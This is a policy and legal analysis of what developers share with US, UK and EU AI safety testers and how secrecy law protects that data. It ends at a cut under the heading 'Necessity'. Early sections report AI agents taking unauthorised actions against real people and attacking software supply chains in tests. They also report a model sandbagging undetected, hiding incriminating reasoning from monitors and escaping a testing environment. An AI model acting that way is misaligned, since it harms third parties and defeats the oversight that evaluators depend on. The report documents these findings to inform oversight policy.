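The UK's AI Security Institute has published more about individual tests. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed a significant improvement in multi-step simulated cyber-attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in July the institute tested versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that neither company sold. The institute had switched off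 the companies' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, so a model with reduced safeguards can cause trouble for the institute holding it even if nobody steals it.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. The institute later found that in simulations Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

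Anthropic did not give the UK institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before launch. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had just seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the real internet, but it could not check the claimed improvement beforehand.

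Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute might lose access to further models from both companies. In October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

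### Training details, weights and internal records

There is less evidence about the more sensitive half of the table. The New York Times and the UK institute give different accounts of how much companies tell the institute about training details. The information Anthropic and OpenAI described giving the testers in 2025 was mostly about safeguards, which a company can explain without disclosing how it trained the model.

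Neither company listed model weights among what it provided. A developer can run an unprotected model on its own computers and let the institute use it remotely, so an institute that receives such a model may not have a copy of it. Testing in classified environments, which CAISI's 2026 agreements allow, might require a copy on government machines, but NIST did not say whether it does. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of its Astra models and has tightened access to them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An institute that accepted weights would need to protect them at least as well, or the weights would be easier to steal from the institute than from the developer.

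The same document indicates what internal deployment records contain. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, to compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This ratio is harmless to publish, but the underlying tasks would presumably show a rival what OpenAI's engineers were working on.

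The UK institute has come close to this kind of record. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch how a company's models behave. A tester could do this with invented examples, without seeing a real log, but would have to ask for real logs to learn whether a monitor misses the misbehaviour that actually occurs.

### How access limits a tester's conclusions

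Access through an interface is often called black-box access because the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Deeper access might include versions without safeguards, internal scores and design documents. The deepest access, often called white-box access, lets the tester study the model's weights and internal calculations. With shallower access, the tester can rule out fewer explanations for a result.

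One such explanation is refusal. Suppose an institute asks Larkmoor's new model 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. The model refuses 70 of them and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Its score is 24%, yet it was right on 80% of the questions it tried. To find out whether it could have answered the 70 it refused, the institute needs a version that does not refuse. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supplying "helpful-only" models, which let the testers measure capability and score harmful output more precisely.

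When an attack is blocked, a tester also may not know whether the model refused, a filter stopped the reply, or the company closed the account. OpenAI removed some of this ambiguity by switching off parts of its defences. Unlike an outsider, a tester who can see a filter's scores learns how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

Low scores may reflect too little time or computing power. In the American hacking tests, o1's success rate was 35% on an average single attempt, but 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. Both institutes acknowledged in 2024 that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. A tester might well learn more from three months with an ordinary interface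 than from three days with every internal document.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, is a harder problem. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could sandbag without being detected. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Reading a model's reasoning therefore provides less assurance than it used to, and OpenAI concluded that it needed auditing methods that go beyond reading it.

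In December 2025 the UK institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It has also studied white-box control, which uses information from inside a model to help oversee it. If such methods prove necessary, an institute would need either the model's weights or a developer willing to run the analysis for it. Holding the weights would mean protecting a more dangerous file, while relying on the developer would make the institute depend on the company it is testing.

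Deep access can also make results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that the British testers had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so some of the failures they found would be much harder for a malicious user to trigger. Skilled testers can also find flaws with shallow access, as CAISI showed when it broke into a released version of ChatGPT Agent.

Most of this case for deeper access comes from companies and institutes that took part in the testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described a comparison between similar testers with and without the additional material, so their accounts cannot establish how much it helped. Still, the companies had good commercial reasons to share less, so their decision to keep sharing suggests they found it worthwhile.

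### The developer's trade-off

Giving an institute more access produces better findings but increases the damage from a leak. Suppose that an institute would find 4 serious flaws in a developer's safeguards with interface access alone, and 12 if it also had the design documents. Suppose too that a leak would cost the developer $2 million without the documents and $100 million with them. If the chance of a leak is 1%, sharing the documents raises the expected loss from $20,000 to $1 million, or about $120,000 for each additional flaw found. If the chance is 10%, each additional flaw costs about $1.2 million, and the developer might reasonably keep the documents to itself. An institute with poor security will therefore learn less, even if it never has a leak.

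Developers can limit the damage from a leak and still get some of the benefit of sharing. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company can cut off a stolen account, whereas it could not recall a stolen copy of the weights. Information about a flaw also loses value once the company has fixed it. If CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent had leaked a week after OpenAI fixed the problem, it would have been little use against OpenAI, though it might have given others ideas for attacking other products.

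Larkmoor's quarterly file belongs in the last row of the table. Its figure for the share of tasks led by AI overlaps with internal deployment records, since the company would have to count those tasks from its logs, but its chip-hours also show how much computing the automation uses. Of the institutes' published tests, those on AI development come closest to this subject. In 2024 the American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning tasks. Even a high score there would not show how much of Larkmoor's research was led by AI.

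NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI do not describe any company handing over such figures in their accounts of the testing. Google DeepMind may have shared some under its British memorandum, but the government has not disclosed what the company sent.

Companies shared their safeguard designs because they got help in return, but they would get less for sharing acceleration data. UK AISI said its safeguard testing was meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. A developer that shares its safeguard designs gets back a list of flaws to fix. If Larkmoor shared its acceleration data, the government would understand the risks better, but Larkmoor would get no such list and would have to worry about another copy of its most sensitive figures.

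## US law on keeping developers' information secret

If Larkmoor gives its quarterly file to the US institute under an MOU, American law protects the copy fairly well from journalists and rivals, but much less from other parts of the federal government. The protection comes from a criminal statute that binds government employees, an exemption in the public-records law and a presidential order about notice, all decades older than the institute. Under a CRADA, another statute also applies.

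### The Trade Secrets Act

Section 1905 of the federal criminal code, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, which reproduces the section, shows that it also covers private firms' employees on loan to an agency under a particular exchange programme. The section does not list ordinary contractors, so an outside firm that helps the institute run its tests has to be bound to secrecy by its contract.

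According to the copy of the statute published by Cornell University's Legal Information Institute (LII), protected information includes "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", along with confidential statistics and the sources of a company's income and spending. Larkmoor's chip-hours would qualify both as statistics and as a description of its operations. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be dismissed.

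Prosecutors seldom use the Act. They must prove that the defendant was a federal employee and disclosed confidential information, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an entry in the Justice Department's archived manual for prosecutors. A federal appeals court also held in United States v. Wallington (1989) that the defendant must have known the information was confidential. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions under the Act in fiscal year 2026, though the count may not cover the whole year. The low number could mean that officials rarely leak company data or that the government rarely pursues those who do.

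A company cannot sue for damages under the Trade Secrets Act, but in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company can ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision to release the company's information in breach of the Act. The Court rejected the government's argument that the Act was aimed only at employees who leak, and applied it to official releases as well.

The Trade Secrets Act prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law". The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any requested record that no exemption covers, and this requirement counts as authorization. So in practice, the Trade Secrets Act protects Larkmoor's file from a public-records request only if an exemption covers the file.

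### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. Courts in Washington, D.C., define a trade secret narrowly under FOIA, as something like a formula or process used to make a product, so Larkmoor would rely on the broader category of confidential commercial information.

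For 45 years, most courts treated information that a company had to supply as confidential only if its release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned this test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamps. The department refused, and lost at trial because the judge found that any competitive harm would not be substantial. The Supreme Court sided with the shops by six votes to three, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

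The Court left open whether a government assurance of privacy is essential. The question hardly matters for Larkmoor if its MOU promises confidentiality. The promise would not be enforceable as a contract, but it would still be evidence that the government gave an assurance of privacy. A developer that signs a non-binding MOU without such a promise therefore gives up an easy legal advantage.

Larkmoor would also no longer have to prove that a rival could exploit the figure of 53 million chip-hours, as it might have had to before 2019. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm, because otherwise a business could keep information from the public just because it preferred secrecy. Congress had already added a separate harm test in 2016, under which an agency may generally withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an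 interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In Seife v. FDA (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the interest Exemption 4 protects is the company's own commercial or financial interests. Larkmoor could easily show that releasing last quarter's figures would cause such harm, but this would be harder to show for figures five years old.

US law protects embarrassing information less than valuable information. In a 2023 case about the suppliers of an execution drug, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could have commercial consequences. A developer's report that its model had deceived its testers might therefore fall outside the exemption for commercial information, even if releasing it would damage the company's reputation. The public has reason to welcome this limit, although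 it may discourage companies from reporting such incidents voluntarily.

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (1987) requires agencies to warn a company before they release information that it has marked as confidential, or that the agency has reason to think is confidential. The company gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and give the release date.

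### What a CRADA adds

The CRADA statute (15 U.S.C. § 3710a, *Cooperative research and development agreements*) contains two secrecy rules that are easy to confuse. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, a web page with a short summary above the full text, conflates them and wrongly implies that a partner's secrets are protected for only five years.

The statute bars the laboratory from ever disclosing a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained through the work. If the research itself produces a result that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may protect it from release for up to five years after its creation, or up to 30 years in some nuclear cases. Congress set almost the same two rules for another federal research programme in a section of the U.S. Code (2010).

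The five-year rule can protect test results that an MOU might not. Suppose CAISI gives Larkmoor's unreleased model 50 research tasks and the model completes 31. The government produced that 62% score itself, so it is doubtful that the institute "obtained" it from Larkmoor, as Exemption 4 requires. Under an MOU, Larkmoor would have to argue that the score reveals information it had supplied. Under a CRADA, the director could keep a score produced on 1 March 2027 secret until 1 March 2032. The director has no duty to do so, however, so Larkmoor should ask for a promise of secrecy in the agreement.

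| Protection | What it does | Does it cover data received under an MOU alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Punishes federal employees who disclose company secrets without legal authority | Yes |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Lets an agency refuse a public-records request | Yes for what the developer supplies; doubtful for the institute's own test results |
| Executive Order 12600 | Gives the company a chance to object before release | Yes |
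| CRADA rule on a partner's secrets | Forbids the laboratory to disclose them | No |
| CRADA rule on research results | Lets the laboratory withhold them for up to five years | No |

For a file that Larkmoor compiled itself, the practical benefit of a CRADA is more certainty that NIST can withhold it. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that a separate statute requires agencies to withhold. The CRADA statute qualifies, but the appeals court in Washington has held that the Trade Secrets Act does not. With a CRADA, NIST's lawyers could rely on a clear statutory ban on disclosure as well as on Exemption 4.

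### A public-records request for Larkmoor's file

Suppose Larkmoor emails CAISI its table, marked confidential, in October 2026 under a non-binding MOU that promises secrecy. In January 2027, a journalist asks NIST for every record from Larkmoor about automating its research.

The journalist need not give a reason, and a rival's law firm could send the same request. NIST has 20 working days to respond, with extensions, and agencies often take much longer. The main danger at this point is that copies have spread. If an official forwarded the table to the Energy Department in November, the journalist can ask that department too, and its records staff may not know where the numbers came from. If Larkmoor had only shown the table on a screen during a meeting, the government would have no copy to release, only its officials' notes.

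Next, NIST has to notify Larkmoor. The marked attachment should trigger a notice, but an official's notes of a phone call may not. If Larkmoor's head of research mentioned the jump from 10% to 24% on the call, a records officer reading the notes might take the numbers for the official's own estimate and release them without telling the company. Larkmoor may also hear nothing if NIST has already decided to withhold a record, because an agency need not notify the owner in that case.

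If the notice gives Larkmoor ten working days to object, its lawyers should explain for each figure in the file that the company keeps it private. Agencies usually treat a missed deadline as consent to release. If Larkmoor's chief executive had told an investors' conference in November that AI now led "about a quarter" of the company's research, Larkmoor would struggle to defend the 24%, though it could still defend the chip-hours. The objection letter also becomes a government record that others can request. If it explained that the figures are sensitive because automated research grows in proportion to computing power, the letter would be as useful to a rival as the table.

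NIST then decides what to release. It must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so it would probably black out the nine figures and might release the row headings. Readers would then learn that Larkmoor measures how much research AI leads and reports the answer to the government every quarter. Poor redaction could also reveal the relative lengths of the figures. If NIST covered each figure with a box of the same width, the first box in the top row would be narrower than the other two, because 4% has one digit fewer than 10% and 24%.

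Either the journalist or Larkmoor can challenge the decision in court. If the journalist sues, the judge reviews the decision afresh and may read the file in private, while NIST has to justify each redaction, usually in a public list describing what it withheld. Larkmoor cannot count on the government to appeal if it loses. In the Argus Leader case, the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal after losing at trial, and a grocers' trade association took over the defence.

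If NIST instead decides to release the figures, Larkmoor would be the one to sue. The judge would mostly review the record NIST had when it decided, so Larkmoor may be unable to raise an argument it left out of its objection letter. Larkmoor would also need a court order blocking publication before the release date, because published figures cannot be made secret again.

A well-marked file would most likely stay protected through all of this. A stray number in someone's notes is at greater risk, so prompt written confirmation after a call is worthwhile.

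### Reuse by other parts of the government

Congress wrote these protections mainly to prevent release to the public. Agencies commonly treat a transfer to another agency for official purposes as "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. The Act also binds the officials who receive the information, so they cannot publish it or pass it to a rival. But it does not restrict how they use it inside the government, which could draw on figures a company gave to testers when making a purchase, conducting an investigation or bringing a lawsuit.

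Congress is the hardest body to keep developers' information from. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress, and courts generally assume that committees will protect the secrets they receive. In Ashland Oil v. FTC (1976), the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee a company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from legal action over what they say in official proceedings, so if a senator read Larkmoor's 24% figure aloud at a hearing, the company would have no remedy in court.

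This possibility has become more pressing since the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey predicting so many subpoenas that "They are going to need to plant new forests". It also reports that Democrats and outside groups want oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee investigating those disclosures could subpoena the companies directly, but asking the institute might be quicker because it already holds material from several of them.

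The Justice Department could ask the institute for the file or, in a criminal case, obtain a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors could also be interested in whether the file is accurate, because it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even in a voluntary report. Larkmoor would not be at risk for an honest choice about how to count tasks, such as leaving out 500 routine jobs, but if it left them out to mislead the institute, the table could become evidence against it.

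A procurement office would face even fewer obstacles. The institute's memorandum with the General Services Administration connects it to federal buyers. Federal law protects companies' bids for contracts, but Larkmoor's file is not a bid. A buyer who saw the file could infer that the company's research costs were changing quickly and press for a lower price. Unless Larkmoor's agreement limits who may receive the data, the company would have trouble showing that anyone had broken a rule.

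The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has the most obvious interest at present. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that it was investigating the leading laboratories. Section 8 of the FTC Act requires government departments to give the commission their records on a company when it asks for them and the president directs them to comply. Without that direction, the institute could still share the file voluntarily. The FTC must not publish trade secrets, so the main danger to Larkmoor would be an investigation based on information Larkmoor had volunteered.

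The usual reply to these concerns is that the agencies could get the information anyway. The FTC can order a company to answer questions, and a grand jury or a congressional committee can subpoena documents. This is a fair point about material that investigators already know about, such as emails and contracts, but it is weaker for acceleration data. An investigator who has never seen Larkmoor's table would not know that the company tracks the share of research tasks led by AI, and might not think to ask. If Larkmoor shares the file with the institute, the rest of the government learns what to demand.

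### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that Argus Leader strengthened FOIA's Exemption 4, that a company can insist on a CRADA today, and that developers have kept sending unreleased models without any new statute. But this record mostly concerns test access and safeguard designs. Developers get less in return for sharing acceleration data, so a weaker fear of disclosure could be enough to stop them.

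The main argument for a dedicated statute is that only Congress can restrict reuse of developers' information across the whole government. A statute would also make the institute harder to reorganise. Congress has still not formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it at will. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Californian Republican behind most of the House bills, has argued that it is unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency for the same work. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that writing the institute into law was important, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

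In the Senate, four members from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would give the center a legal basis, and an earlier version cleared the commerce committee in 2024 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). The House has gone further on secrecy. Its science committee approved H.R. 9363, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0 in June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the main text before the committee, would make three changes to the protection of information that developers provide:

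- It would put the information under Exemption 3, so the developer would not need to show that it was confidential.
- It would forbid anyone to make the information public without the developer's consent.
- It would forbid federal, state, local and tribal governments to use the information to regulate the developer's related activities.

Under this bill, Larkmoor could send its table under an MOU and have nearly the same protection from public-records requests as under a CRADA. The ban on regulatory use would be new and valuable to developers, but it has gaps. A procurement office could still use the table, because buying a product is not regulating it. The ban might not stop a prosecutor, and it would not prevent a congressional committee from asking for the table. Its effect on the FTC is uncertain, because lawyers could dispute whether a lawsuit over deceptive advertising "regulates" a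 company.

The ban might also be too broad. If the FTC independently subpoenaed a table that Larkmoor had already given to the institute, Larkmoor could argue that the information was now off limits to every regulator. Companies would then have a reason to send the institute whatever they least wanted investigated. The committee's text does not preserve agencies' right to use information they obtain by other means. Adding a sentence that does would solve the problem.

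Its rule on publication is stricter still, with no exception for emergencies. If Larkmoor's figures pointed to an urgent danger, the center could not publish them without the company's permission. It could send an assessment to the National Security Council, which might be enough if the White House wanted to act. Another clause lets the director publish the center's own evaluations as he sees fit, but the text does not specify which rule prevails when an evaluation would reveal information the developer supplied.

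The text would also end the whole section, including its secrecy rules, five years after enactment. A file that Larkmoor submitted in the fourth year would have special protection for about a year and would then depend on Exemption 4. A better draft would let the center expire but keep the duty of secrecy for data it already held.

According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the committee also adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that tasks the center with assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development. If the bill became law, the center would have a duty to study the subject of Larkmoor's file and could offer a statutory promise of secrecy in return for information. It would still have to ask, since the bill keeps its agreements with developers voluntary.

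The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the amount Congress allowed for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also written a broader draft bill, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It has nearly the same secrecy clause as H.R. 9363, with a three-year limit, but would also make the center review audits of large developers and refer problems to the attorney general and other regulators. The clause covers information supplied by any body able to "develop or evaluate" advanced AI, which appears to include some of the auditors. The center might therefore have to refer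 an audit finding that regulators had no right to use.

The draft would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports of serious safety incidents, and would require the center to limit access to staff who need to know. Each state that opted in would hold its own copy of the reports, and the developer would have to check whether that state's public-records law protected them.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would make reporting compulsory for large developers and exempt the assessment reports they give the Commerce Department from FOIA. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said a model had just escaped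 its developer's testing environment and called this an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The FOIA exemption would keep much of the detail from the public, although the bill would also require developers to publish summaries and redacted audit reports.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If this became law, Larkmoor could have to report some of its figures, and its choice between an MOU and a CRADA would matter less than the secrecy rules Congress attached to the reports.

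None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian business newspaper report, says that House Republicans hoped to pass a version before then. It mentions $100 million a year, which matches the broader draft rather than H.R. 9363. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, predicts that the Democratic majorities will press for rules on advanced models, but says the scope and timing of those rules are uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign them.

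A developer sharing data this winter should therefore negotiate on the assumption that no new statute is coming. Even a strict clause limiting who may receive the data would not keep it from a congressional committee.

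## UK and EU law on keeping developers' information secret

The UK has no equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. Its institute holds developers' information under the general rules for government information, many of which judges developed case by case. The EU's AI Act contains both the power to demand developers' information and an article on keeping it secret.

### An institute without a statute

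The AI Security Institute was a directorate of DSIT until July 2026. The prime minister then divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's privacy notice, written before the move, named DSIT as the body in charge of people's personal data. Since the institute is still not a separate legal entity, a developer that sued over a leak would be suing the government.

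No act of Parliament governs the institute. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested the models without a statutory footing and that the government had promised legislation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, announced none and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

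Ministers have sounded keener to legislate since the hacking incidents of summer 2026. ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reported that Narayan, the AI minister, would look at a law requiring tests before release if it seemed useful. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

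Because no statute set up the institute, no secrecy offence applies specifically to its staff. A British tax official who leaks a taxpayer's details commits a crime under the act that set up the tax authority. An institute official who leaked Larkmoor's table to a journalist would normally lose their job, but might well not have committed a crime.

The prime minister could also move the institute and its files to another department without asking Parliament. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so the testers share a department with officials who influence what AI the government buys. Larkmoor might have been more willing to send its figures to a science ministry than to a potential customer.

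### The duty of confidence

The main protection for Larkmoor's file is a rule of common law, which is law made through judges' decisions. In Coco v Clark (1969), the High Court in London set out three conditions for a claim. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's harm. If an official passed Larkmoor's table to a rival, Larkmoor could show all three.

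The duty does not depend on a contract, so it can protect a file that Larkmoor sent under a non-binding memorandum. It also attaches to the information, so it would have survived the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. But a memorandum can weaken a claim if it anticipates sharing across government, as OpenAI's does.

British judges have also limited how officials may use a company's secrets, which the US Trade Secrets Act hardly does. In the Ingenious Media case (2016), a senior tax official had talked off the record to two journalists about a film-investment company. The Supreme Court held that he had breached confidence. It also stated the principle that a public body that receives confidential information under a legal power or public duty must not, in general, use it for other purposes. Larkmoor could cite this principle if the Cabinet Office used the 24% figure to bargain over the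 price of a contract.

The principle does not prevent disclosures that a statute allows. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to help that agency do its work. Such a disclosure does not breach any duty of confidence. The institute could therefore lawfully send Larkmoor's table to GCHQ without telling the company, as long as the table was relevant to one of GCHQ's functions, such as national security.

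Unlike the US Trade Secrets Act, UK law would let Larkmoor sue the government for damages over an unlawful disclosure. Stopping a disclosure in advance is harder, because courts do not grant injunctions against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim. They instead declare what the law requires, and ministers normally respect that. A newspaper that obtained the table would also owe a duty of confidence if it knew the figures were secret, but it could argue that publishing them served the public interest.

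### Official secrets and foreign spies

Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act 1989 to replace a much wider offence from 1911. The Act covers only certain subjects, chiefly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. Officials and government contractors who make a damaging disclosure on one of these subjects can go to prison for up to two years. The Act does not protect Larkmoor's table, which falls under none of these subjects.

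The Act might cover other files that the institute holds. Its part on crime covers information whose release would be likely to lead to an offence. Prosecutors could argue that this includes a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, particularly if the method yields hacking tools. The Act would more clearly cover test results that draw on secret intelligence about chemical weapons.

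The National Security Act 2023 more closely addresses Larkmoor's main fear. Section 2 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority for a foreign power, or with the intention of benefiting one. The Act defines a trade secret broadly enough to include the 53 million chip-hours, because the number is not generally known, publication would reduce its commercial value, and a company would be expected to protect it. An official who sold the table to a foreign intelligence service could face up to 14 years in prison, compared with one year under the US Trade Secrets Act. Section 2 would not cover an official who gave the table to one of Larkmoor's rivals in London out of friendship, though one who took money might have committed fraud or bribery.

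### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a British public body for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the body normally has 20 working days to reply. Some of the three exemptions that matter most to a developer are qualified, so the body must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

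| Section | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? | Larkmoor's own figures | The institute's score for Larkmoor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 41 | Information from outside the department, if its release would be a breach of confidence | Not under the Act, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence | Yes | Probably not |
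| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from someone else. To withhold a 62% score that the institute produced by testing Larkmoor's model, the department would therefore have to rely on section 43 or section 24. If the arguments for and against release were evenly balanced, the department would have to release the score under section 43, but section 41 would let it keep Larkmoor's own table secret.

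A minister can certify that national security requires an exemption under section 24, and the certificate is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it. Section 23 gives absolute protection to information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. If the institute sent Larkmoor's file to GCHQ and received an analysis in return, no public-interest argument could force the institute to disclose that analysis under the Act.

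The terms of a secrecy agreement are easier to get than the secrets it protects. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that section 41 did not apply to the terms of an agreement between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair, because the two sides had negotiated them together and so the council had not "obtained" them from the airline. By the same reasoning, a journalist who asked the Cabinet Office how long it may keep Anthropic's data would have to overcome the exemptions for commercial interests and national security, but probably not the one for confidences.

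DSIT's published replies concern easier questions. In September 2024 someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and what the conference would cost the public. DSIT's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) shows that the department answered within a week and disclosed part of the information. The requester complained that the reply described some of the guests but did not give the criteria for choosing them. DSIT's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) records the outcome of a second request as "Information disclosed".

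In 2026 the consultancy Valliance asked about the government's memorandum with OpenAI, and DSIT replied that it had carried out no trials under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). DSIT gave this answer even though it embarrassed the government, which suggests that officials do not automatically refuse questions about AI companies. None of these requests asked for the terms on which developers send models for testing, so the exemptions remain untested on the issue that matters most to a developer.

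Narayan's refusal to give MPs a "running commentary" on testing would not be enough to answer such a request. The Act requires a department to confirm whether it holds the information, unless confirming would itself cause the harm an exemption guards against. If the Cabinet Office did not want to reveal that Larkmoor sends it a quarterly file, it would have to explain why the file's existence is sensitive.

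Larkmoor also has weaker rights than it would have under US law. Under official guidance, British departments should consult a company whose interests a release might affect, but the company has no legal right to a warning like the one in Reagan's executive order. Only the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Act. Larkmoor should therefore ask the institute to promise in writing to notify it of any request and wait for its comments.

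### Article 78 of the AI Act

The EU AI Office's duty of confidentiality is easier to find. Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, and "any other natural or legal person" involved in applying the Act. An outside expert whom the AI Office hires to test Larkmoor's model would therefore have a duty under the Act itself, whereas an outside firm working for the American institute may be bound only by its contract.

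Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. They must also protect the effective working of the Act, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The purpose given in Recital 167 is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, which makes reassuring companies a by-product.

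Trade secret protection has an exception, borrowed from the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. It covers people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, or to expose wrongdoing in the general public interest. If an official found that Larkmoor was hiding a serious accident and told a newspaper, the official might rely on this exception, although the EU's rules for its own staff would require other steps first.

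#### Necessity

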